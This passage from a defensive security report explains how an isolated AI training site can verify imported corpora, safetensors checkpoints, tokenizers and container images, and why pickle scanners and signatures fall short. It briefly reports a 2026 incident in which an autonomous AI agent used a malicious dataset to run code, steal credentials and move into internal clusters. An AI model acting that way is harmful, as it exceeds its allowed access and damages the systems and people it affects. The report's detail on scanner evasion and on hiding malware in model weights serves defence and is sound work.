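The diode also gives some protection. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* concerns vLLM, a program that serves language models. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message that revealed a memory address, which cut the guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. A diode keeps such messages from reaching the attacker. An attacker could still make many blind guesses in a corpus of a billion images, and some of Hacktron's attacks worked only after thousands of uploads. But wrong guesses tend to crash the decoder, so the site should treat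 repeated crashes during an import as a possible attack rather than just restart the job.

### Text and token numbers

Web pages and PDFs can both be converted to plain text in UTF-8, the standard encoding. UTF-8 stores a character in one to four bytes, and the first byte determines how many follow. A verifier can check a file one byte at a time, tracking only its position in the current character and which byte values are legal next. It can also reject most control characters. The file needs only the length of each document in bytes followed by its text, and the last document must end exactly at the end of the file.

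The text has to cross uncompressed, or the verifier would need a decompressor. If Common Crawl's August text triples in size when unpacked, which is a guess, transferring it at 9 gigabits per second takes about five hours instead of an hour and a half.

Token numbers are even simpler to verify. A tokenizer splits text into pieces and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, every number must lie between 0 and 127,999. The model uses each number to look up a row in a table, so a larger number would point past the table's end. The verifier only has to compare each number with the limit and check that the record lengths add up to the file length. At 9 gigabits per second, 281 million four-byte numbers arrive each second, which an ordinary processor or an FPGA can easily handle.

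Even a program this small can contain errors. A 32-bit counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion, so a verifier that used one to add up the lengths in a 15-trillion-token corpus could approve lengths that did not match the data. The vocabulary also contains reserved numbers, such as the marker that opens the user's turn in a conversation. These should not appear in a web page, and the isolated site may want the verifier to reject them too.

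Most sites would probably do better to import text and tokenize it inside the isolated environment. The 60-terabyte corpus is the same size in either form, so tokenizing it first would not speed up the import. It would also tie the imported copy to one tokenizer, and a developer who wanted a different vocabulary for the next model would have to import everything again. Importing text exposes the tokenizer to untrusted input, but a tokenizer is a far smaller program than a PDF reader.

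### Pixels, sound and video

An image can cross as a raw pixel array with a short header that gives its width, height and number of color channels. The verifier checks that these three numbers are within set limits and that their product equals the number of bytes that follow. Every possible byte is a valid brightness value, so the rest of the file cannot be malformed.

Raw images are larger than compressed ones. A 512 by 512 pixel image with three color channels takes 786,432 bytes raw, about ten times the 80,000 it might take as a JPEG. For a billion images, that means storing 786 terabytes instead of 80, and transferring them at 9 gigabits per second takes eight days instead of 20 hours.

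Much the same is true of raw audio, which is a list of samples. If each sample is a 16-bit number, every possible value is valid. The table compares the main types of data, assuming that the compressed originals run at 32 kilobits per second for speech and 5 megabits per second for video.

| Data | What crosses | Size | Compared with the compressed original | Time at 9 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
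| 15 trillion tokens of text | UTF-8, or four-byte token numbers | 60 TB | about 3 times | 15 hours |
| 1 million hours of speech | 16,000 samples a second | 115 TB | 8 times | 28 hours |
| 1 billion images | 512 × 512 pixels | 786 TB | about 10 times | 8 days |
| 1 million hours of video, reduced | 256 × 256 pixels, 2 frames a second | 1.4 PB | 0.6 times | 15 days |
| 1 million hours of video, full | 1920 × 1080 pixels, 30 frames a second | 672 PB | 300 times | 19 years |

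The method becomes impractical for full-quality video. Even at 100 gigabits per second, the transfer would take 20 months, and the site would then have to store 672 petabytes. Video compression saves so much space because successive frames are nearly identical, and storing raw frames loses all of that saving. Sampling two small frames a second makes the data smaller than the original file, but a model trained on it would learn little about how things move.

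Another way to shrink the data is to run a trained encoder on the low side. It replaces each patch of an image with a number from a fixed codebook, much as a tokenizer does with text. A 512 by 512 image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels becomes 1,024 numbers, or two kilobytes at two bytes each, and the verifier needs only the range check it already uses for tokens. But the encoder permanently discards detail, and a later model that needed a better encoder would need a new import. A site that insists on full video has to run a decoder behind the diode. Hacktron recommends processing images in a hardened sandbox that is discarded afterward, and the site should decode video the same way. The sandbox should output only pixels, which the site can check as they leave.

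A site may want to compress its verified pixels again on the high side to save storage. This is safer than importing JPEGs, because the site would later decode only files that its own encoder wrote. Encoding still carries some risk, since one of the flaws that Pillow fixed in October had existed since 2013 and occurred when a program saved a compressed TIFF image.

### Dataset files that contain more than data

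Developers often distribute datasets in formats built for tables and arrays, such as Parquet. A Parquet file stores a table column by column and has a directory at the end that gives the position, encoding and compression of each piece. Even if the file contains only numbers and text, the software reading it has to follow the directory and run several decoders. A site should therefore handle a Parquet file like a PDF, unpacking it on the low side and sending each column across as a plain array with a declared length.

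According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processed uploads for the company, which hosts models and datasets. The attacker, an autonomous AI agent, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. HDF5, a format for numerical arrays, lets a file refer to data stored elsewhere. The security company Elastic reports that the dataset first used this feature to refer to local files on the machine, including secrets, and then ran code through a template hidden in its configuration.

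The HDF5 feature is a documented part of the format, so a verifier that allowed everything in the specification would have accepted that file. The site therefore has to choose a format that cannot express dangerous features. For example, a format that consists only of a length followed by that many numbers cannot refer to another file or contain a template.

Transform and verify would not have protected the Hugging Face machine, though, because that machine was doing the converter's job. The compromise was serious because the machine held credentials and could reach other clusters. For a low-side converter to be expendable, it must hold no secrets and connect only to its source of files and the verifier. It also needs limits on time and memory. Pillow's *12.3.0* (2026), the release notes for a July version, describes one file that expands without limit when unpacked and another that puts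 the program in an endless loop. Among billions of web files, some will have these effects by accident.

### What the site gives up

Converting documents to plain text can lose headings, links and table layout, and it often garbles mathematical notation in PDFs. The site can keep some of this information by importing extra fields, such as a page's address, capture date and license, which will be useful if it ever has to remove a source, but each field needs its own check. Bratus warns against treating such metadata as harmless, since some program will eventually read or display it, and attackers have exploited software through metadata before.

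The high side also can't go back to the original files when a better way to extract text from PDFs appears, which happens regularly. The remedy is to keep the originals on the low side, rerun the conversion there and import the result. For 60 terabytes of text, the transfer takes 15 hours, plus the time for conversion and approval. This inconveniences researchers who like to experiment with extraction, but it is a weak reason to bring a PDF reader inside.

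A compromised converter is a more serious problem, because it can change what the documents say. The verifier would approve the altered text, just as it approves a page that was already poisoned on the web, but an attacker who controls the converter can rewrite every document that later passes through it. Everfox's appliance can start a separate process for each item so that one file cannot affect the next. A corpus converter should do the same, though with billions of pages it may have to start a new process for each batch instead.

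The site can also convert the same originals twice, with different software on separate machines, and compare the results. For lossless image formats the two arrays should match exactly. JPEG decoders may round slightly differently, so that comparison needs a small tolerance. Two PDF extractors will produce different line breaks, columns and footnotes even without tampering, and a careful attacker could hide a changed sentence among the differences. Running the same extractor on a second, clean machine makes tampering easier to detect, because the outputs should be identical, but a file that exploits the extractor may compromise both machines in the same way. The site can reasonably rerun a random sample on clean machines and investigate any mismatch.

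### Why office documents are harder

A guard for office documents has to deliver a file that a colleague can open and edit, with its formulas, fonts and comments in place. It therefore has to rebuild a complex file on the high side, where a word processor with millions of lines of code will open it. A training program needs none of these features, so the converter can permanently discard the complicated parts of the format. The site can also discard any item that fails.

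Bulk training data is easier to verify than office documents, at least for text, still images and speech. The files that developers collect don't have to cross the boundary, because they can be converted to token numbers first. An FPGA could check those numbers more completely than any product can check a spreadsheet. The main exceptions are full-quality video and material whose value lies in the original file. For example, a developer who wants to train a model to repair broken spreadsheets or edit PDFs needs real spreadsheets and PDFs, along with the programs that open them. The site then has the same difficulty verifying those files as an office guard does.

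## Format verification of model checkpoints

A checkpoint consists almost entirely of arrays of numbers, so a verifier should be able to check it much as it checks token numbers or pixels, if the file format allows it. Pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, is hard to verify because a pickle file is a small program. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, is simple enough for a short verifier to check completely. Most developers who release models openly now use safetensors, so a site can refuse pickles without losing much.

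### Why loading a pickle can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a simple virtual machine inside Python. Some instructions put a number or a string on a stack, and others assemble the items on the stack into lists and dictionaries. One kind looks up a function by name in any installed Python module, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. These last two let Python rebuild objects of any type, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs a system command while the file loads, before anyone has used the model.

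Most AI developers use PyTorch, which saves a checkpoint as a ZIP archive, according to *Serialization semantics* in its documentation. The archive holds the numbers in separate files, plus one pickle file, data.pkl, that describes how to assemble them. Nearly all of a 140-gigabyte checkpoint is therefore plain arrays, and the pickle file, which is the dangerous part, is usually under a few megabytes.

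### Why refusing pickles is safer than scanning them

Model-file scanners read a pickle without running it and look for signs of an attack, such as the name of a function that starts other programs. To be reliable, a scanner would have to know every harmful function in every package on the machine and interpret the file exactly as Python does. An attacker needs to find only one omission, and can test a file against the public scanners before sending it.

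*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports 22 ways AI software can end up loading a pickle from a model file, 19 of which scanners missed entirely. It also collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Almost all of them got past every scanner, and even the best scanner missed up to 89%. *ShadowPickle* (2026) tested new attacks against ten scanners and four model-hosting sites. The attacks evaded all of them to some degree, and one variant succeeded 63% of the time across the scanners.

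Researchers built these files to evade scanners, so the figures measure what a skilled attacker can achieve. They don't measure how many of the malicious files now in circulation a scanner would catch, but that matters less to a site that expects skilled attackers. A scanner on the low side can still provide useful warnings, but a clean result is a poor reason to let a pickle cross. A guard that accepts only safetensors doesn't need to recognize pickles, malicious or not, because it rejects every other format.

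### What weights-only loading restricts

PyTorch has a safer way to read its own files, called weights-only loading, which replaces Python's open-ended function lookup with a fixed list. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the list covers PyTorch's tensor types (tensors are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions), the internal functions that rebuild tensors, and two simple Python containers. The loader cannot import anything else while it reads the file. This mode became the default in PyTorch 2.6.

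Weights-only loading is a form of allowlisting and is much stronger than scanning, but the loader still follows instructions that an attacker may have written. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let a crafted model run commands despite weights-only loading. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, or 9.8 on the older scale. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. OSV's *PyTorch*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, notes that the official documentation had treated this mode as safe, so careful users were relying on it.

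A second flaw followed nine months later. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) rates its severity at 8.8. The loader did not properly validate some instructions or check that the declared number of elements matched the data in the archive. A crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0.

PyTorch's documentation now warns that weights-only loading doesn't prevent denial of service and that memory corruption may still be possible. Users can also weaken the mode themselves. When it refuses a file, the error message tells users who trust the source that they can either turn the restriction off or add the missing function to the list of allowed functions. An engineer with a stalled training run may well turn it off. PyTorch has an environment variable that forces weights-only loading everywhere,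 and an isolated site should set it as a second layer of defense.

PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, ranks the choices in the same order. Safetensors is the safest but supports the least, weights-only loading exposes much more code to attack, and nobody should ever load an untrusted file without restrictions.

### A verifier for safetensors

A safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is text in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file holds the tensors' values. The safetensors documentation requires the tensors to fill this last part without gaps. A verifier can check a file in six steps.

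1. Read the first eight bytes as a whole number, N, with the least significant byte first. Refuse the file if N exceeds a set limit or if fewer than N bytes follow. The Safetensors library has a limit of 100 megabytes. A site can set a lower one, since a header for 50,000 tensors needs only about 5 megabytes at 100 bytes each.

2. Read the next N bytes as a narrow form of JSON. The first character must be an opening brace, and only spaces may follow the closing one. Each tensor needs a unique name in plain characters and exactly three fields: number type, shape and a pair of offsets. Safetensors also permits a free-form map of text strings, which the site can drop.

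3. Look up the number type in a short list of permitted types, which gives the size of each number. Recent versions of the format include types smaller than a byte. For these the verifier should count in bits and require a whole number of bytes in total.

4. Check that every dimension in the shape is a whole number within a set range, then multiply the dimensions together, refusing the file if the product becomes too large for the verifier's arithmetic.

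5. Sort the tensors by starting offset. The first must start at zero, each of the others must start exactly where the one before it ends, and the last must end at the end of the file. This rules out gaps, overlaps and extra data.

6. Check that the length of each tensor's byte range equals the product of its dimensions times the bytes per number.

A tensor of 4096 by 4096 numbers at two bytes each has 16,777,216 numbers, so its range must be 33,554,432 bytes long. If it comes first in the file, its offsets are 0 and 33,554,432, and the next tensor must start at 33,554,432. If an attacker changes only the shape in the header to 4096 by 4097, the tensor needs 33,562,624 bytes, which doesn't match the offsets, so the verifier refuses the file.

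Even the official safetensors library once lacked some of these checks. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports on a five-day audit by the security company Trail of Bits, which found ten problems, none of high severity. One was that the library accepted extra data after the last tensor, so an attacker could build a file that one program loads as a safetensors model and another loads as a different model in a different format. To demonstrate this, the auditors published their report as a file that is both a valid PDF and a ZIP archive of such examples.

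The library also multiplied dimensions without checking for overflow. A tensor of 4,294,967,296 by 4,294,967,296 numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> elements, and a 64-bit counter wraps around to zero at that value. The library would have computed a size of zero bytes and accepted an empty range for this tensor.

Repeated names are harder for a guard to handle. The official library rejects a header that lists the same name twice, but Python's JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular reader for the Go language uses the first. If a guard and a training program use different readers, the guard may approve one set of tensors while the program loads another. Dahlgren and colleagues count nine of the ten problems as resolved, but Hugging Face addressed repeated names only by improving the documentation. The tenth problem remains because PyTorch produces tensors with no elements, so the library has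 to accept them. A site can refuse them unless a model it needs contains one.

The site can avoid differences in how JSON parsers read a header by writing a new one, just as a guard writes a new message. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended replacing JSON with a custom binary encoding in the next version of the format, but a site can already use such an encoding at its own boundary. The low-side converter turns the header into a table with fixed-width fields, the verifier checks the table, and high-side software writes a new safetensors header from it. A fixed-width table is also easier to check in hardware than JSON.

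Nearly every pattern of bits in the last part of the file represents an ordinary number. The exceptions are infinity and "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. Both can spread through a model's arithmetic and ruin a training run. The official library doesn't check for them, but a verifier easily can, because in the usual 16-bit formats both have every exponent bit set to one. This test takes little computing, like the range check on token numbers.

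The verifier should also compare the tensors with the model's design. In a model with 80 identical layers, each layer should have the same tensor names and shapes. An extra tensor that the model never uses could hold any data, and a check of the file format alone would accept it.

### Converting older checkpoints

Some older models and many checkpoints from developers' own training runs exist only as pickles. Converting a pickle to make it safe requires loading it. Dahlgren and colleagues found that Hugging Face's conversion program loaded files without restrictions, so a malicious model could run code during the conversion. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a confirmation prompt. The conversion therefore belongs on an expendable low-side machine with no secrets, like the conversion of PDFs.

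Conversion is easier to check for weights than for documents, because a correct conversion copies each number exactly. Two clean machines converting the same checkpoint should produce tensors that match bit for bit, and any difference is a reason to stop the import. If one machine uses weights-only loading and the other uses a separately written reader, it is harder for one malicious file to compromise both.

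Checkpoints for resuming training need a little more work. The running averages have the same shapes as the weights, so they fit in safetensors. The other items, such as the step count, learning rate and random number generator state, can cross as a short list of numbers with fixed ranges.

### GGUF and the companion files

GGUF is a format for running models on ordinary computers, often with weights compressed to a few bits each. kshirol-dev's tutorial *File Formats* explains that a GGUF file contains everything, including the tokenizer, architecture description and weights, whereas a safetensors model keeps its configuration and tokenizer in separate files. Having everything in one file is convenient for users but gives a verifier more to check in that file.

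GGUF's compressed number types need a different size rule because they store weights in blocks. In one common 8-bit type, each block holds 32 weights in 34 bytes, two of which store a shared scale. A 4096 by 4096 tensor of this type has 524,288 blocks and takes 17,825,792 bytes. A verifier can check these sizes too, but it needs a separate rule for each type.

The metadata in a GGUF file is harder to handle because it can include a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the model's input format. The template is a small program with conditions and loops that the software running the model interprets, so a correctly structured file can still carry code. If that software doesn't confine the template, the template may be able to call other functions on the machine. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face used a template in a dataset's configuration in this way.

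Everfox advertises a webinar, *Secure AI Data Aggregation and Model Transfer*, on bringing safetensors and GGUF files into classified networks. Networks that only run models may need GGUF, but training sites seldom do, because developers usually train from the uncompressed weights.

A safetensors model comes with the same extra material in separate files. Each kind needs its own rule.

| Companion file | What it contains | A reasonable rule |
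|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Number of layers, sizes and other settings | Accept only named settings within fixed ranges; drop any setting that refers to code |
| Index | Which file holds each tensor, for models split across files | Rebuild it on the high side from the verified files |
| Tokenizer | Vocabulary and rules for splitting text | Check that each entry has a unique number below the vocabulary size; take splitting patterns from an approved list |
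| Chat template | A small program that formats conversations | Drop it for training; otherwise write one inside |
| Custom model code | Python code for an unusual architecture | Refuse it on this path and treat it as a software import |

Some splitting patterns take an extremely long time to process certain texts, which could stall the tokenizer. Custom code is the most serious item because some published models come with Python files that the loading software runs if the user agrees. Such a model can run code when someone loads it, even if its safetensors weights are clean. The site should use its own reviewed code for each architecture and exclude models whose architecture it has no reviewed code for.

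### Data hidden in the weights

A verifier confirms that the weights are valid numbers, but valid numbers can also contain hidden data. Changing the last bit of a weight makes almost no difference to what a model does, so an attacker can use that bit to store data. A model with 70 billion weights can hold 8.75 gigabytes this way, which is a sixteenth of the file at 16 bits per weight.

One bit per weight is a cautious figure for 32-bit models. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a substantial number of low-order bits can be overwritten in many kinds of model without degrading them, with a 1% loss of accuracy as the limit. In *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) hid a 134-kilobyte script and a 9-megabyte program in four small language and vision models. The data had almost no effect on the models when it took up the lowest 16 of the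 23 fraction bits in a 32-bit weight, and even at the deepest settings the worst loss of accuracy was 0.78 percentage points.

Large models usually come in 16-bit precision, which leaves less room for hidden data. The most common 16-bit format for training, bfloat16, has only 7 fraction bits. Converting a 32-bit model to bfloat16 discards the lowest 16 bits of each weight, along with nearly all of any data hidden in them.

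Data hidden in a model's weights does nothing until another program collects the bits, puts them together and runs the result. Running the model doesn't do this, because the computer multiplies and adds the weights without treating their last bits as instructions. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, assume that a small routine extracts and runs the hidden data when the model loads. They give malicious pickles and code packaged with a model as ways to deliver the routine.

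A site that accepts only verified safetensors and refuses custom code closes both of those routes. But the site also imports container images and kernels, and an attacker could put the extraction routine in one of them. The routine would be hard to spot because it contains only ordinary tensor operations and none of the malicious program it reconstructs. An attacker with access to both import paths could therefore send a large program in a checkpoint and only a short routine in the software.

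### Removing hidden data

The site can destroy data hidden in a checkpoint's weights without finding it, by changing the weights slightly. Foundjem and colleagues hid data in the lowest 19 bits of each weight, then compared seven treatments. Random guessing would get half the bits right, so recovering only 50% of the bits correctly means the data is gone.

| Treatment | Hidden bits still correct | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Time per model |
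|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the low bits with a varied pattern | 50.3% | +0.10 | 0.05 s |
| Overwrite the low bits with one fixed pattern | 50.0% | −0.09 | 0.04 s |
| Round to 8 bits and convert back | 50.1% | −0.07 | 0.9 s |
| Fine-tune on 256 clean examples | 54.7% | −0.38 | 13 s |
| Add random noise | 68.5% | +0.02 | 0.6 s |
| Alter selected weights | 90.0% | −0.05 | 1.5 s |
| Flip random bits | 97.3% | −0.01 | 2.6 s |

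Each accuracy test used 512 examples, so one example changes accuracy by about 0.2 points. Apart from fine-tuning, every average change in the table is smaller than that, so the accuracy differences between treatments mean little. The differences in recovered data are large. Overwriting works because it replaces every bit that held the data, and it worked equally well when the attacker added repetition or error-correcting codes.

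Adding noise is a poor way to destroy data hidden in a model's weights. After noise, about 31.5% of the hidden bits were wrong, with wide variation between runs. Claude Shannon's formula gives the share of a noisy channel that a sender can use reliably as 1 − H(p), where p is the error rate and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With p = 0.315, H(p) is about 0.90, so an attacker with a good enough error-correcting code could still use about a tenth of the hidden space. In a 70-billion-weight model with 8.75 gigabytes of hidden space, that is about 875 megabytes, more than enough for malware.

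All four models had between 86 million and 125 million weights in 32-bit precision, and Foundjem and colleagues have not tested accuracy at lower precision. If overwriting time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 70 billion would take well under a minute, plus the time to read and write the file. Testing is still needed to determine how many of the 7 fraction bits in a bfloat16 weight a site can safely overwrite, but models generally tolerate 8-bit rounding well, so losing one bit is unlikely to do much harm.

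Wood and Stringer remove hidden data by moving the weights instead. Inside a model, each layer passes a list of intermediate values to the next, and the order of the list is arbitrary. Applying the same shuffle to the rows of the matrix that produces the values and the columns of the matrix that uses them leaves the output unchanged. Wood and Stringer combined shuffles within layers with one that runs through the whole model, and so moved every weight to a new place. An earlier method had moved less than two thirds of them.

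The researchers tested the shuffle on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, using three published ways of hiding data. They could not recover the data after the shuffle in any trial. The earlier method never removed data from the model's embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. The researchers also used their own hiding technique to fill Mistral 7B to capacity with a 714-kilobyte image file, and they recovered the image perfectly from a valid safetensors file. Shuffling the model destroyed the hidden image.

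In exact arithmetic the shuffle would not change the model's output, but computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different results. The most likely next token stayed the same at 98.7% of positions for TinyLlama and 97.1% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. TinyLlama's output also changed less than it did under any of the three quantization methods compared, two of which were 8-bit.

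A site could reasonably both shuffle the weights of any outside model and overwrite their low bits. Shuffling defeats published hiding methods, which depend on finding data in expected places. A future method might not depend on this, but overwriting would still destroy the hidden data if it sat in the low bits. If the checkpoint includes running averages from training, the site has to shuffle them in the same way as the weights, or training will resume with the wrong averages. It should also overwrite their low bits, since they offer just as much room for hidden data.

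Either treatment changes the file's hash, so the site has to check the publisher's signature first, then clean the model and record its new hash. Neither treatment is designed to remove a behavioral backdoor, and shuffling preserves one because it leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

### The eight-agency guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published joint advice on these risks with national cybersecurity agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and updated it in March 2026. The advice is also available as a PDF, NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*.

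The agencies recommend formats that cannot execute code, fixed descriptions of a model's computation ("immutable graph formats"), and safe loading options such as weights-only. They say these methods "rarely have significant downsides" compared with ordinary serialization. They also tell organizations to treat everything from the web as untrusted, check hashes and signatures, and keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved. They recommend quarantining outside datasets on dedicated isolated systems, and a training site can do the same for models in its staging area.

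This is sound advice, but the agencies list non-executable formats and safe loading options together without ranking them. PyTorch's own policy ranks them, and both serious flaws in weights-only loading were public before the March update. An isolated site should follow PyTorch's order and treat weights-only loading as a backup.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recognize that attackers can hide malware in weights or metadata. They suggest disrupting it with pruning (removing weights), compression and fine-tuning, though these methods often reduce performance somewhat. In the experiments with small models, compression worked better than fine-tuning, which left some of the hidden data readable and reduced accuracy the most. The agencies also suggest model scanners, but warn that it can be hard to verify how well these tools work and that users should assess them before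 relying on them.

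## Allowlisting, inspecting and rebuilding container images and compiled kernels

A site can refuse pickled checkpoints because developers can deliver the same weights in a format that carries no code. Container images and compiled kernels have no such substitute because they have to contain code. The premise about function is most plausible here, because a file can pass every format check and still contain a hostile program. Organizations that bring software into protected networks rely mostly on allowlisting, which means accepting only named formats, sources or objects. They trust a program because of who released it or who has already examined it. Attackers exploited that trust several times in 2026, so a site that expects skilled attackers also has to inspect what it can and build as much as possible from source.

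### What an allowlist proves

Suppose an engineer wants to import a container image with a new version of a training framework. A format allowlist admits any well-formed container image. Rejecting malformed images protects the software that unpacks them, but it gives no evidence about the programs inside.

An allowlist of sources admits an image if it comes from a named publisher, and the usual evidence is a digital signature. The publisher computes a hash of the image and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the bytes are safe or that the signer was authorized to use the key.

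An allowlist of exact objects admits an image only if its hash matches one that the site has already approved. This is the strictest rule, but a matching hash proves only that the image is identical to the approved one, so the rule's value depends on how reviewers checked that image before listing its hash. The site must also make a new decision for every release. A list of trusted sources admits new releases automatically, but it also admits anything sent by an attacker who has taken over a publisher's build system.

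### Signatures on models and containers

A model usually consists of many files, and an attacker could combine genuine weights with an altered tokenizer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature that covers all the files together. As with the manifest for a corpus, the signing program lists every file with its hash and signs the list, and the receiving site checks the files against it. The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the weights. Publishers can use their own keys, a company's certificates, or Sigstore, an open-source signing service.

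*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced version 1.0 of the software in April 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. One of its examples is a 131-gigabyte copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but it would still be valid if a backdoor had entered the model during Meta's training.

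NVIDIA's instructions also have users download the public certificate from the same service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace both. An isolated site should get the certificate by a separate route, check it once with NVIDIA staff and keep it.

Cosign, Sigstore's tool for container images, lets a publisher sign an image without keeping a long-term key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, or the build system identifies itself automatically. Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes and records the signature in a public log. This leaves no long-term key to steal, but an attacker who controls the account or build system can still obtain a valid signature.

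### Checking signatures without internet access

An isolated site can check all of these signatures. GitHub describes how to do this for its attestations, which are signed statements of which code repository produced a file. Staff download the attestation and a file of trusted keys on a connected machine, then import both along with the software and GitHub's checking program. Inside the site, the program checks the signature against the imported keys and the repository's name against the one the site expects.

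If a project changes its name, someone else may be able to create a repository under the old name, and an offline check cannot detect this. GitHub therefore recommends also comparing the repository's permanent ID number, at least for attestations from outside GitHub's own service.

For containers, Red Hat (2025) describes a tool that copies images and their signatures into a registry on a disconnected network. In Red Hat's guide *Verifying signed artifacts in an offline environment*, users also carry in the trusted keys and point Cosign to the copied keys. Petrov (2026) explains how Sigstore distributes these keys. One signed file lists the name, size and hash of every key file, and another records the current version of each list, so an attacker cannot mix old lists with new ones.

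Revocations are harder to handle because they happen after the import. GitHub warns that an offline site will not know about any key revoked since it last generated the file of trusted keys. That file has no built-in expiry date, so old signatures keep passing indefinitely. A site that imports a new file every week may trust a stolen key for up to a week after its revocation, plus the time for approval. With quarterly imports, this could last three months. The site should set its own maximum age for the file and refuse new software once the file exceeds it.

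Revoking a key also doesn't affect software already inside. The site needs a record of which installed programs each key signed, and it should import a list of hashes of known malicious software. A million 32-byte hashes take up 32 megabytes, which a 9-gigabit diode carries in about 0.03 seconds. This list can bypass slow approvals more safely than software can, because a false entry could only block a program, not admit one.

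### Malicious releases from trusted publishers

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities in container images, so a staging area might well run it. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers turned Trivy into malware. In late February 2026, they used a misconfiguration in the project's automated build system to extract an access token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some, and on March 19 the attackers used those to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of a companion tool to malicious code. That code collected passwords and keys before running the real scan, so users saw the output they expected.

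Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) describes container images that attackers uploaded to Aqua Security's own repository with the company's own credentials. Docker could not distinguish the uploads from normal releases. An allowlist of sources would have admitted them. There would also have been no reason for another vulnerability scanner to flag them, because the attackers had not exploited a bug in Trivy's code.

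An allowlist of hashes would have blocked the redirected tags, because a tag's owner can move it to different contents but a hash always refers to the same bytes. But a site that approved version 0.69.4 as a routine update on March 19 would have added the malicious hash to its allowlist. Docker therefore advises users to check both an image's hash and signed evidence of how it was built.

That evidence has failed too. Under trusted publishing, npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, accepts releases directly from a project's approved build process. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a compromised package that carried valid evidence of this kind. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a separate flaw in the same system, affecting packages with 10 million downloads. Attacks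 can also spread quickly from one publisher to many. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reports that credential-stealing malware spread from a single compromised account across hundreds of packages.

A waiting period would have helped with Trivy. The malicious program was available for about three hours and twenty minutes, and the last infected images disappeared within four days of the first attack. A site that held every new release in staging for two weeks, then checked it against the latest list of malicious hashes, would have caught them all. The rule fails when an attack takes longer than the waiting period to discover. In 2024, a maintainer of xz, a compression tool in most Linux systems, released a version with a backdoor that went unnoticed for nearly five weeks until an engineer found it. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the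 site needs a faster route for those, with more review to make up for the shorter wait.

The diode would also have kept the Trivy malware from sending out the credentials it stole, but it wouldn't stop malware that corrupts a training run, because that doesn't require an outgoing connection.

### Inspecting a container image

A container image has three main parts. The layers are compressed archives of files, each adding to or changing the layers below it. A configuration file gives the command to run, the user account and other settings. The manifest lists the configuration and every layer, each with its size and hash. Changing one byte in a layer changes that layer's hash and therefore the manifest, so the hash of the manifest identifies the whole image.

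A guard can check the manifest as strictly as a safetensors header by requiring a fixed set of fields, confirming that every listed part is present with the right size and hash, and refusing anything extra. It can then unpack the layers within set limits on size and time. The guard can easily recognize device files, programs that run with administrator rights, and file paths that lead outside the image's own directory, and it can refuse them unless the site has approved an exception. The configuration needs similar rules because it can make the container run as an administrator or load an unexpected library at startup.

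The guard can also check the types of files inside an image. An image for training should contain programs for the site's processors, Python source, libraries and accelerator kernels, and probably no office documents or disk images. The guard can then compare each file's hash with those that software publishers list for their packages. In an image with 50,000 files, matches might account for all but a few hundred, few enough for people or AI reviewers to examine. A match shows that a file is unaltered, though the publisher may have released a malicious one.

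A component list, often called a software bill of materials, names the packages in an image and their versions. Software can match the list against databases of known vulnerabilities. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain* observes that current import checks cover malware, file type and origin but not what the software contains. Sonatype sells tools that check the contents, but these can miss vulnerabilities when version numbers are missing. Its own scan of the components shipped in a flight control program found no violations, though a third of them had no usable version number and so could never match a vulnerable version. A guard should therefore count a component without a usable version number as a failure.

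The list remains useful after the import. As Sonatype suggests, the site can bring in signed vulnerability data on a schedule and recheck the stored lists against it. A library that had no known flaws in March may have a serious one by June, and the site can find every image that contains it without rescanning the images. The site also has to deliver a fix, which takes as long as its import process.

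### Wrapping opaque files

The programs that unpack and inspect an image can have exploitable bugs, so the site has to inspect images on an expendable machine. Some cross-domain systems wrap such files until they reach that machine, encrypting or otherwise transforming them so that no machine on the way can open or run them by accident.
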